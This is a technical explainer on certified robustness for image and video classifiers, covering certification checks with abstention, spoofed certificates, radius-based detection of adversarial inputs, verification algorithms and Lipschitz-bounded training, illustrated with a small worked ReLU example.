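One response is to certify each input z as it arrives. If the decision is constant within ε of z, the system returns it. Otherwise the system abstains, for instance by passing the case to a person. This check has to be fast, but Mangal and colleagues cite results from a 2021 verification competition in which leading methods needed as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. They favour checks based on a Lipschitz constant, because the system can compute that constant once, before deployment.

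Theorem 5.4 in the same paper states that if the system does not abstain on z, then z is not an adversarial example. The proof centres a ball of radius ε on z instead of on the original input x. If the system does not abstain, the check has shown that every input in this ball gets the same decision as z. The attacker moved x by at most ε to produce z, and distance is symmetric, so x is in the ball. The attack therefore did not change the decision.

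The table applies the check to four inputs in the running example, again under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3.

| Live input z | Distance from (1, 0) | Decision | Radius at z | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | 0.1 | A | 0.4 | passes |
| (1.3, 0) | 0.3 | A | 0.2 | abstains |
| (1.6, 0) | 0.6 | B | 0.1 | abstains |
| (2, 0) | 1 | B | 0.5 | passes |

The system returns A for (1.1, 0). The original decision was A whether that input is clean or a perturbed version of (1, 0). The system abstains on (1.3, 0), although the decision there is still A, because the original could have been a nearby input in class B, such as (1.55, 0).

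The check is most useful when an attack within the budget has succeeded. Suppose the clean input was (1.3, 0) and the attacker moved it by 0.3 to (1.6, 0), changing the decision to B. The radius at (1.6, 0) is only 0.1, so the system abstains instead of returning the wrong answer. It would also have abstained on the clean input. A failed check therefore doesn't show that anyone has tampered with z, and an attacker may cause abstentions on purpose.

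### Why clean inputs need twice the radius

A clean input passes the live check if its radius is greater than ε. All its perturbed versions pass only if the decision is constant out to a distance of 2ε from the clean input.

To prove that this is enough, suppose every input within 2ε of x has the same decision as x. Let z be any input within ε of x, and let w be any input within ε of z. By the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour,

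‖w − x‖ ≤ ‖w − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

So w and z both have the same decision as x. Since w could be any input within ε of z, the decision is constant there, and an exact check certifies z.

To prove that a radius smaller than 2ε is not enough, suppose some input w within 2ε of x gets a different decision from x. The midpoint z of x and w lies within ε of both, so the decision is not constant within ε of z, and the system must abstain at z. An attacker with budget ε can force this by moving x to z.

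At (1, 0) the radius is 0.5, which is more than ε = 0.3 but less than 2ε = 0.6. Every perturbed version keeps the decision A, but the system abstains when the first number is 1.2 or more, which happens for a sixth of the inputs within ε. At (0, 0) the radius is 1.5 and every perturbed version passes. With an incomplete verifier, the system may abstain on some perturbed versions even when the radius is above 2ε, because the verifier can fail to prove robustness that exists.

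This requires inputs from different classes to be farther apart. If a network classifies two clean inputs correctly and their true classes differ, their 2ε balls cannot overlap, so the inputs must be more than 4ε apart. On an image dataset where the closest pair from different classes is only 3ε apart, no network can classify every clean input correctly and also accept every perturbed version of it. The system can still avoid returning answers that an attack has changed, but it will have to abstain on some inputs.

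### Attacked inputs can have certificates too

The last row of the earlier table is a problem for the live check. Suppose the true class at (2, 0) is still A. An attacker who moves the input from (1, 0) to (2, 0) gets the wrong decision B, and the check at 0.3 certifies that decision.

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) bases its main objection on cases like this. Papers usually describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that the starting input is clean and correctly classified, which an experimenter with labelled data can verify but a deployed system can't. If the input is already adversarial, the nearest input that changes the class may well be a correctly classified one. The paper concludes in Theorem 1 that a certificate may belong to a right or a wrong decision,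 so its existence does not show whether anyone has attacked the input.

They add an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same class to every input with an expected score of 0.75. It certifies every input, although its decisions carry no information. On a balanced test set with ten classes, both its accuracy and its certified accuracy would be 10%. The problem is visible in certified accuracy, which uses the true labels, but would not be visible in a count of certificates.

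*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrates adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates in experiments on real classifiers. The attacks change the inputs by large amounts, as measured by the certified distance.

Two assumptions explain why Theorem 5.4 and Theorem 1 reach apparently contradictory conclusions. One theorem states that a certified live input is not an adversarial example, and the other states that it may be.

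The first is the bound on the attacker. The proof of Theorem 5.4 relies on the original lying within ε of z. The move from (1, 0) to (2, 0) has size 1, so the original lies outside the certified ball and the proof does not apply. The spoofed certificates also depend on the original lying outside the certified ball.

The second is that the original decision was correct. In the proof, "not an adversarial example" means only that the network makes the same decision on z as on the original input. In the five-input test set, the network wrongly assigns (0, 2) to class A, with a radius of 0.5. If that input arrives unaltered, the live check passes and the system returns a certified wrong answer.

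If the attacker stays within ε, the network was right about the original, and the true class has not changed, then a certified decision on z is correct. Cullen and colleagues concede the central part, that the decision stays constant if the attacker is known to be bounded by ε in the certified distance. Both theorems are therefore right, and the dispute is about whether anyone running the system can know that the assumptions hold. Nobody can tell from z whether the attacker stayed within ε or whether the network was right about the original. An operator might support the bound with facts about how inputs reach the system, and might use test data to estimate how often the network is right, but that estimate is a rate over many inputs and does not assure the operator that the network was right about this one.

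Cullen and colleagues are also right that a certificate doesn't detect tampering, even by a bounded attacker. The input (1.1, 0) could be clean or altered, and the check passes either way. If the attacker stays within the bound, this does no harm, because the network would have chosen A in both cases.

### What a certified wrong answer costs the attacker

A simple inequality shows how far an attacker has to go to obtain a certificate for a changed decision. If x and z have different decisions, then

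MSR(x) + MSR(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖

If the two radii added up to more than the distance between x and z, some point on the straight line between them would lie inside both safe balls. The network would then have to give that point two different decisions, which is impossible.

An attacker who wants to change the decision and have the new one certified at ε must therefore move the input by at least the original input's radius plus ε. From (1, 0), this distance is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the first certified class B input to the right is (1.8, 0). So the live check catches some attacks that exceed its budget, such as the move to (1.6, 0). The amount of extra protection depends on the original input's radius, which isn't available to the system.

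The inequality also bears on whether a small radius suggests that an input has been attacked. Cullen and colleagues allow that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certificates because they lie close to a decision boundary, but they call this "only a heuristic, with no theoretical backing". The inequality gives it some backing when the attack makes the smallest change it can. Such an attack moves x by barely more than MSR(x), which leaves a radius of almost zero at z. If the attacker continues past the boundary, the inequality allows the radius at z to grow with every further step.

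### Do small radii flag attacked inputs?

Two research groups have tried to use the radius to flag suspect inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, computed ℓ∞ radii for six groups of images: correctly classified images, naturally misclassified images, and images produced by four attack settings. Two settings used the fast one-step attack, with changes of 0.1 and 0.05 per pixel. The other two used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change, and HopSkipJump, a black-box attack.

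They began with a network of about 100 units trained on MNIST, small enough that they could compute nearly exact radii. Correctly classified images had much larger radii than any other group. Each query to the complete verifier took 11 seconds on average, too slow for live use, so they switched to an incomplete one that took less than a second. Some of its lower bounds were zero, and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact radii.

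They then tried a larger MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy and rejected any input whose proven radius was below a threshold. The table shows the share rejected in two samples of 100 inputs per group.

| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified | One-step, 0.1 | One-step, 0.05 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48–49% | 59–62% | 79–87% | 89% | 100% |
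| 0.010 | 3–4% | 75–80% | 95–97% | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.016 | 24–28% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.010, the screen works well and also catches most natural errors. The ranking of the attacks by radius is consistent with the inequality. HopSkipJump and Carlini–Wagner aim for small changes, and the inputs they produce have the smallest radii. The one-step attack changes every pixel by a fixed amount and often pushes the input further past the decision boundary.

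This screen is a statistical filter, not an application of Theorem 5.4. A certificate at 0.010 proves that no change of up to 0.010 can alter the decision, but the one-step attacks used changes five and ten times as large. To guarantee protection against those attacks, Liu and colleagues would have had to certify inputs at 0.05 or 0.1. No input to this network had a proven radius above about 0.04, so the system would have abstained on every input, including clean images.

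The screen did much worse on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 73.7% accurate. In a sample of ten inputs per group, the average proven radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0016 to 0.0017 for the one-step attacks. The Carlini–Wagner inputs still had a much smaller average, 0.0003. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the network's low accuracy. The size of the one-step attacks may also matter, because a step of 0.05 is about 30 times the average proven radius and can move an image well inside another class.

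*EagleEye* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2018) uses an estimate of the radius instead of a proof. Its program randomly alters pixels in the most influential parts of an image and records how many it must alter to change the decision. It then does the same for "shadow" inputs, which are altered copies just across the decision boundary. Changing the decision should take more altered pixels for a genuine image than for its shadows, but about as many for an attacked image as for its shadows.

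The program was tested on 5,000 genuine images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on versions of them altered by four attacks. It detected between 94.4% and 100% of the attacked images, depending on the dataset and attack, and between 87.3% and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. The test used roughly equal numbers of genuine and attacked images, and the share of correct alarms would be far lower if attacks were rare. For one attack on SVHN, the results imply that about 13% of genuine images set off a false alarm. At that rate, if attackers had altered only one image in a hundred, about 93% of the alarms would be false.

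EagleEye accepted 94% to 96% of the genuine images that the network had misclassified, while Liu and colleagues' screen rejected at least three quarters of them at its 0.010 threshold. An input that passes EagleEye is therefore more likely to be correctly classified only to the extent that EagleEye has removed attacked inputs.

Both methods depend on attackers stopping soon after the decision changes. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the check could deliberately look for inputs with large radii. They think such inputs are hard to find on an accurate network, but didn't test this. As a further safeguard, they suggest checking whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution, although the radii of correctly classified images did so on only 25 of their 34 networks.

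Ji and colleagues did test attackers who keep going after the decision changes. These attacks continued until the radius was comparable to that of the original image, with four times the usual limit on the total change. By the inequality above, this requires a total change of at least twice the original radius. Between 27.2% and 94.6% of attempts failed, depending on the dataset and attack. Ji and colleagues describe the success rate as below 40%, but one attack on SVHN succeeded 72.8% of the time. Most of the successful attacks on SVHN needed more than 2.5 times the minimum change. Ji and colleagues expect people or other detectors to notice changes of that size, which may be true for photographs that someone looks at.

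The record of other detectors gives reason for caution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypasses all ten of the methods it examines, which relied on supposed differences between attacked and natural images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason why detection is hard, which is that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts clean inputs and rejects every wrongly classified input within ε of a clean one. We can then classify an altered input z by searching everything within ε/2 of z for an input the detector accepts, and returning that input's class. If the clean original x is within ε/2 of z, the search will find at least x. Any other accepted input it finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its class must also be correct.

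A detector that works at ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2, although the search would take far too long to run. Tramèr uses this result to check the published claims for 14 detectors, and finds that the reported performance of 12 would imply a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built.

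## How the radius is computed or bounded

Both the test-set argument and the live check need a proven radius. In the running example, g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the decision boundary is made of pieces of three straight lines, so we could find the radius by measuring the distance to each piece. A large network's boundary has far too many pieces to list, so most methods only bound the radius.

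### Why exact computation is hard

Each ReLU in a network is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is linear and the distance to the boundary is easy to compute. But the number of on/off patterns can double with every extra ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking the patterns one by one, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. Here, a solution is an input within the budget that changes the predicted class, and anyone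 can check it by running the network.

To see where the difficulty comes from, we can build a network whose radius answers a logic puzzle. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and m clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions, such as "a, or not b, or c", and at least one of them must hold. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning yes, and adds up two kinds of term:

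- For each clause, it adds the inputs together, using 1 − b for "not b", and caps the sum s at 1. A ReLU can do this, because min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
- For each variable a, it computes ReLU(0.1 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.9). This equals 0.1 when a is exactly 0 or 1, and is smaller anywhere in between.

The total reaches m + 0.1n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network chooses class B when the total reaches that value and class A otherwise. When every input is 0.5, the network chooses A, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around that point contains exactly the points whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1. The ball contains a point classified as B only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could compute every radius quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

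This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks don't usually encode logic puzzles, and verifiers settle many queries about them in seconds or minutes. But the result makes it unlikely that any method can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network.

### A switch for every ReLU

Mixed-integer programming handles the on/off patterns by giving each ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1. Let a be the ReLU's input and z its output, and suppose a always lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u in the region of interest. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

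- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u·s
- z ≤ a − l·(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal a, and the first then requires a to be at least zero. If s = 0, the first and third force z to equal zero, and the second then requires a to be at most zero. The network's other operations are already linear. A solver can therefore search for the smallest distance at which the margin falls to zero.

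In the running example, we can call ReLU(x₁ + x₂) the sum unit and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) the difference unit. Starting from (1, 0), the four switch settings give these results under ℓ∞:

| Sum unit | Difference unit | g | Nearest class B input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 − 2x₁ | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| on | off | 3 − x₁ − x₂ | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| off | on | 3 − x₁ + x₂ | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |
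| off | off | 3 | none | none |

The smallest distance, 0.5, is the exact radius. The solver doesn't need a switch for a ReLU that is on throughout the region or off throughout it. Tight limits l and u let the solver omit more switches, which saves a great deal of computation.

A complete verifier that only checks whether a fixed budget is safe can also be used to find the radius, by bisection. Suppose we know the radius at (1, 0) lies between 0 and 1. A query at 0.5 returns the class-changing input (1.5, 0), a query at 0.25 returns a proof of safety, and each further query halves the remaining interval. Ten queries narrow it to about 0.001. Wu and colleagues describe early examples of both approaches. One group ran bisection with Katz and colleagues' verifier Reluplex, which could handle networks of about 300 ReLUs, and another used mixed-integer programming.

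### Interval and linear bounds

Another way to prove robustness, which takes less computation, is to calculate a range that must contain each value the network computes. The interval method does this one operation at a time. If x₁ and x₂ can each move by ε from (1, 0), then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. Each ReLU outputs at most 1 + 2ε, so g is at least 3 − 2(1 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.25, so the interval method proves a radius of 0.25.

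The true radius is twice the bound from the interval calculation, which treats x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as if they could vary independently. An attacker must raise x₂ to maximize the first and lower it to maximize the second, so no single input maximizes both.

Linear bounds avoid this loss because they express each quantity in terms of the original inputs. When ε is at most 0.5, both units are on throughout the ball, so the x₂ terms cancel when their outputs are added: (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Then g is at least 3 − 2(1 + ε) = 1 − 2ε, so linear bounds prove the exact radius of 0.5.

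At (0, 2), interval bounds are already exact. The difference x₁ − x₂ is −2 there, so the difference unit stays off for every ε up to 1. The sum unit outputs at most 2 + 2ε, so g is at least 1 − 2ε. Only one unit is on, so the calculation never combines two extremes that can't occur at the same input.

Linear bounds lose precision when a ReLU may be either on or off. The ReLU's graph has a bend at zero, and no single straight line matches it on both sides. The usual remedy is to enclose the graph in a triangle, with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a as the lower sides and a straight line on top:

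z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

At the input (0, 0), both units' inputs range from −2ε to 2ε, so each unit's output has the linear upper bound z ≤ (a + 2ε)/2. The two upper bounds add up to x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. So g is at least 3 − 3ε, and the linear bounds prove a radius of 1. Interval bounds prove a radius of only 0.75. The true radius is 1.5.

An attack gives an upper bound on the radius. Suppose an attack on (1, 0) ends at (1.6, 0.4), where g is −0.2 and the decision is B. The larger of the two changes is 0.6, so the ℓ∞ radius is at most 0.6. The lower bound is 0.25 from intervals and 0.5 from linear bounds. On the straight line back to (1, 0), the decision changes at about (1.5, 0.33), which reduces the upper bound to 0.5. This matches the lower bound from linear bounds, so the radius is exactly 0.5, and we didn't have to try the other switch settings to find it.

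### Branch and bound

When linear bounds fail to settle a query, branch and bound splits it into cases. Suppose we want to prove that the decision at (0, 0) is constant within 1.2. Linear bounds give only g ≥ 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, which proves nothing. We can split on the sum unit:

- **Sum unit off.** It contributes nothing, and the difference unit contributes at most 2.4, so g is at least 0.6. This case is safe.
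- **Sum unit on.** The linear bound is still −0.6, so we split again on the difference unit. If both units are on, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2.4. If only the sum unit is on, it contributes at most 2.4. In both cases g is at least 0.6.

Three proofs cover all four patterns. In a large network, a single bound can settle an enormous number of patterns at once. If a case remains open, the verifier keeps splitting it until it proves the case safe or finds an input that changes the class. The number of cases it has to check can be exponential at worst, as we would expect from the NP-completeness result.

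α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), it computes the bounds on graphics processors and tightens them by gradient ascent. It also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that remove impossible combinations of values, such as the pair of extremes that made intervals loose at (1, 0). For smaller networks, it passes the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

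### Growing a ball from the input

GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, works outwards from the input. The on/off patterns divide the input space into flat-sided regions, and the network is linear inside each one. GeoCert starts in the input's region and lists the distance to each side and to any piece of the decision boundary there. It then repeatedly takes the nearest item off the list. If the item is a side, GeoCert enters the neighbouring region and adds its sides and boundary pieces to the list. If the item is a boundary piece, the search ends, and the distance to that piece is the radius.

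In the running example, the input (−1, 0) lies in a region where both units are off. There g is 3 throughout, so the region contains no decision boundary. Under ℓ2, its two sides are 0.707 from the input and border the regions above and below, whose boundary pieces are 2.83 away. The region on the right is 1 away, at the point (0, 0), and contains a boundary piece 2.5 away. This is the nearest piece, so the radius is 2.5.

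GeoCert searches in order of distance from the input, so the first piece of the decision boundary it accepts is the nearest one, and the distance to it is the exact radius. If the search runs out of time, the distance it has reached is still a valid lower bound. The search can be slow because the ball may cross a huge number of regions before it touches the decision boundary.

### The Lipschitz rule

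A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change, which gives a lower bound with almost no search. For a network with scores F₁, …, Fₘ and chosen class i, the rule under ℓ2 is:

certified radius = (Fᵢ(x) − highest other score) / (√2 · L)

Here L limits how far the list of scores can move, in ℓ2 distance, per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. The √2 appears because, when the list moves a distance of 1, one score can fall by 1/√2 while another rises by 1/√2, which narrows the gap between them by √2. Brau and colleagues give the same rule for any ℓp distance, with 2^(1/q) in place of √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under ℓ∞ the factor is 2, which is why the ℓ∞-distance network described earlier has a certified radius of half its margin.

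In the running example, class A has a score of g and class B a score of 0. Under ℓ2 the constant is L = 2, so the rule gives 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354 at (1, 0), where the true radius is 0.5. The rule gives a smaller radius because it allows for changes in both scores, although class B's score is constant. Using the scores g/2 and −g/2 instead keeps every decision and margin the same but reduces L to √2, and the rule then gives exactly 0.5.

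Computing L exactly is difficult for a large network. Multiplying the constants of its layers is easier and always gives a valid upper limit on L, but that limit is often far too high. Under ℓ∞, the step that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ has a constant of 2, and so does the step that adds the two ReLU outputs. Their product is 4, although g never changes by more than 2 per unit of change in the input. As with intervals, the calculation assumes that the worst cases for successive steps can occur together.

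The table compares the lower bounds under ℓ∞. Both Lipschitz rows divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant of g itself, so they need no extra factor to account for a second score changing.

| Method | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Intervals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True Lipschitz constant, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
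| Exact radius | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The true constant happens to give the exact radius at all three points because g falls at the same rate, 2 per unit, along the shortest path from each point to the boundary. A network that is steep in one region and nearly flat in another would get poor bounds in the flat region, because a single constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere.

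### A grid justified by a Lipschitz constant

Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to replace infinitely many inputs with a finite grid. They build the grid by changing each number in the input α in steps of size τ. Each grid input represents the small cell around it. If the margin at a grid input is large enough, the Lipschitz constant guarantees that the decision doesn't change anywhere in its cell.

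Every input in the search region lies within half a cell diagonal of some grid input. For n input numbers, the full diagonal is nτ under ℓ1, √n·τ under ℓ2 and τ under ℓ∞. The required condition at each grid input is:

cell diagonal ≤ 2 × margin / (h₁ + h₂)

where h₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the chosen class's score and h₂ is the largest constant among the other classes. If the condition holds at every grid input in the region, their Theorem 1 bounds the error. Let R be the distance from α to the nearest class-changing grid input. Then:

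R − ½ × cell diagonal ≤ MSR ≤ R

The upper limit holds because the nearest class-changing grid input, at distance R, is itself an input that changes the class. For the lower limit, suppose some class-changing input were closer than R − ½ × cell diagonal. The grid input representing it would also change class and be closer than R, which contradicts the definition of R.

In the running example, we search around (1, 0) under ℓ∞, out to a distance of 1, with τ = 0.2. The constants are 2 for class A and 0 for class B, so the condition requires a margin of at least 0.2 at every grid input. The smallest margins, at (1.4, 0) and (1.6, 0), are exactly 0.2, so the condition holds. The nearest grid input in class B is (1.6, 0), at distance 0.6, so the radius lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The condition can fail on a finer grid. With τ = 0.1, it fails because the grid includes (1.5, 0), where the margin is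 zero.

Under ℓ2, the condition is far more demanding for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so half the cell diagonal is 14τ, while neighbouring grid inputs are only τ apart. If the condition holds at a grid input, all of its neighbours must have the same decision as that input, and if it holds across the region, the decision can't change anywhere on the grid. Theorem 1 can therefore show that a region is safe, but it can't measure the distance to a boundary inside the region.

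### Searching the grid as a game

Even a finite grid is too large to check in full, because its size grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the search as a game between two players who take turns. Player I chooses a feature of the image, such as a group of related pixels. Player II chooses one number within that feature and moves it up or down by τ. The game ends when the decision changes or the image has moved beyond the search limit. For the maximal safe radius, the players cooperate to find the class-changing image closest to the original, and its distance equals R. If Player I instead tries to obstruct Player II, the game measures feature robustness.

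To find upper bounds, Wu and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Follow promising moves from the original image to the edge of the tree explored so far.
2. Add the possible next moves to the tree.
3. Play randomly from each new position until the game ends.
4. Pass the resulting distance back up the tree, so that later searches favour the moves that led to small distances.

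Any class-changing image found this way gives a valid upper bound. The bound can only fall as the search continues.

The lower bounds come from A*, a search algorithm that always explores the position with the lowest estimated total distance. The estimate is the distance already travelled plus a minimum for the distance still to go. That minimum is the margin divided by h₁ + h₂. In the running example, the estimate is 0 + 1/2 = 0.5 at (1, 0) and 0.2 + 0.6/2 = 0.5 at (1.2, 0). The estimate is never too high, so the search can't miss a closer class change. When A* has explored every move up to a certain depth without finding a class change, the distance at that depth becomes the new lower bound.

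This lower bound applies to grid inputs. It extends to the inputs between them only if the Lipschitz condition holds, and the true radius can still be smaller by up to half a cell diagonal. Wu and colleagues call the region within their lower bound absolutely safe, but this holds only if the Lipschitz constant is valid and τ is small enough.

### Results on images and a video

For the handwritten 4 discussed earlier, where the upper bound was more than 200 times the lower one, each round of tree search took minutes. Each round of A* took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. Wu and colleagues divided the image into ten features and varied how many the search could alter, with the effort fixed at 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of features the search could alter rose from 2 to 10.

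The upper bounds were more competitive. In a comparison on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the program changed correct decisions by altering an average of 6.11 pixels on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10, taking about four to five seconds per image. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack altered an average of 7.07 pixels, and four other methods altered between 10.85 and 33.86. On CIFAR-10, one other method did slightly better, with 2.62. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues used a version of A* that deliberately overestimates the remaining distance to find class changes faster, so these runs provide no lower bounds.

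*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extends the game to a network that labels the activity in a video. Player I chooses an optical flow, which describes how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next, and Player II changes numbers within it. The distance measures changes to these flows, not to pixels.

Their main example is a video of a hammer throw. After 20 rounds of a gradient-based search, the upper bound on the radius was 5,670.31 under ℓ2. The network labelled an altered version at that distance as front crawl with 99.86% confidence. After 1,000 rounds of A*, the lower bound was 52.95, so the upper bound was about 107 times the lower one.

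Wu and Kwiatkowska state that their lower bounds cover every input within the given distance, not only those on the grid, but their error bound allows the true radius to be half a cell diagonal smaller than the grid value. The computation was also slow. Calculating the gradient took around 30 minutes per frame, and A* could take hours to raise the lower bound once the tree was large.

The lower bound is much larger, 548.68, for changes that brighten every pixel in a frame equally. An attacker who can only alter brightness has far fewer options. We can't compare this bound directly with 52.95 because it measures distance between videos rather than between flows.

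### A loose bound or a fragile network?

The small lower bound for the hammer throw may reflect a weak proof and not a fragile network.

A second network shows how this can happen. Let h(x) = 3 − ReLU(2x₁), where a positive score again means class A. Within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of (1, 0), h and g both equal 3 − 2x₁, so both have a true ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 at that point. Yet interval bounds prove a radius of 0.5 for h and only 0.25 for g. Someone who compared the networks by these bounds would conclude that h is twice as robust, but the bounds differ only because g splits x₂ into two terms that later cancel.

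The same caution applies when comparing trained networks. If one network has a larger certified radius than another, its true radius may be larger, or the verifier's lower bound may just be tighter for its weights. An exact method, or a strong attack on both networks, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Training can narrow the gap by moving the boundary away from the training examples and by favouring weights that give tight bounds. For example, training that rewards large interval bounds would favour network h over g, even though the two make the same decisions near (1, 0).

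Some training methods use these bounds. For each example, the program computes the worst scores that interval or linear bounds allow within ε, then adjusts the weights to try to keep the correct class ahead even with those scores. CORA, a tool in the 2025 competition, can train networks with zonotopes, which are shapes that track the variables different quantities share, so terms like the two copies of x₂ can cancel.

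Another approach is to control the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve all ℓ2 distances and so stretch no direction more than another. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose this limit during training:

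- **A penalty in the loss.** The program penalises weight matrices that are not orthogonal. This usually brings them close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- **A formula for the weights.** The program trains free numbers and converts them into weights by a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1.
- **A restricted update.** Each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, so the weights never leave the permitted set.

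A small Lipschitz constant is not enough, because the margins may be tiny too, so the loss function must reward large margins. One option is to penalise each example by √2·L·ε minus its margin when this difference is positive. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the target margin is about 0.707, so a margin of 0.4 gives a penalty of about 0.307 and a margin of 0.8 gives none.

GloRo, a related method, adds an extra class for abstention, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the original winner still has the highest score, its margin is larger than √2·L·ε, and the Lipschitz rule certifies the decision at ε. The network can be trained to avoid abstention using an ordinary loss function.

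Brau and colleagues compare a standard network, ResNet-56, with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The standard network starts with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. The difference is not due to a loose bound, because an actual class change limits the standard network's radius.

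In the ideal case, a two-class network's score equals the distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to approach this. For other networks, training for large certified radii can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. For example, one common loss function has a "temperature" setting that lowers this accuracy but raises certified accuracy at large perturbation budgets.

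More training data also raises certified accuracy. Adding images from generative models has raised it by as much as 8%. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the training set adds about 5%. At that rate, a gain of 20% would require sixteen times as much data.

### Verifiers and certified networks in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition tested verifiers on networks that their designers had not necessarily trained for certification. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for an undecided case, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the right answer is usually not known in advance, so if two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce a working counterexample. Of the seven tools in the final ranking, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

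Each benchmark, a set of related queries, had a total time limit of six hours, so one with 100 queries could allow 3.6 minutes for each, and one with six could allow an hour. These are upper limits, not average running times, but they show how long the organisers considered reasonable for a single input and perturbation budget. Finding a radius by bisection would take several such queries.

The competition's benchmarks included networks of very different sizes, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLUs each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track. Tools attempted the networks in the competition but could not necessarily settle every query about them.

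Once training has fixed the bound L of a Lipschitz-bounded network, a single run gives both the decision and a certified radius, without a separate verifier. Each input therefore takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

Until recently, most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and larger versions soon stopped improving. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. For comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues' certified MNIST network of 2018 had a single hidden layer.

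LipNeXt uses the restricted-update approach, with an approximation that adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. It also replaces convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time can preserve all ℓ2 distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels in each direction and combines them with orthogonal matrices.

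Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt achieves higher certified accuracy under ℓ2 than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the improvement over those networks was up to 8% at a perturbation budget of 1. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, whereas those from randomised smoothing hold with a stated probability and apply to a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

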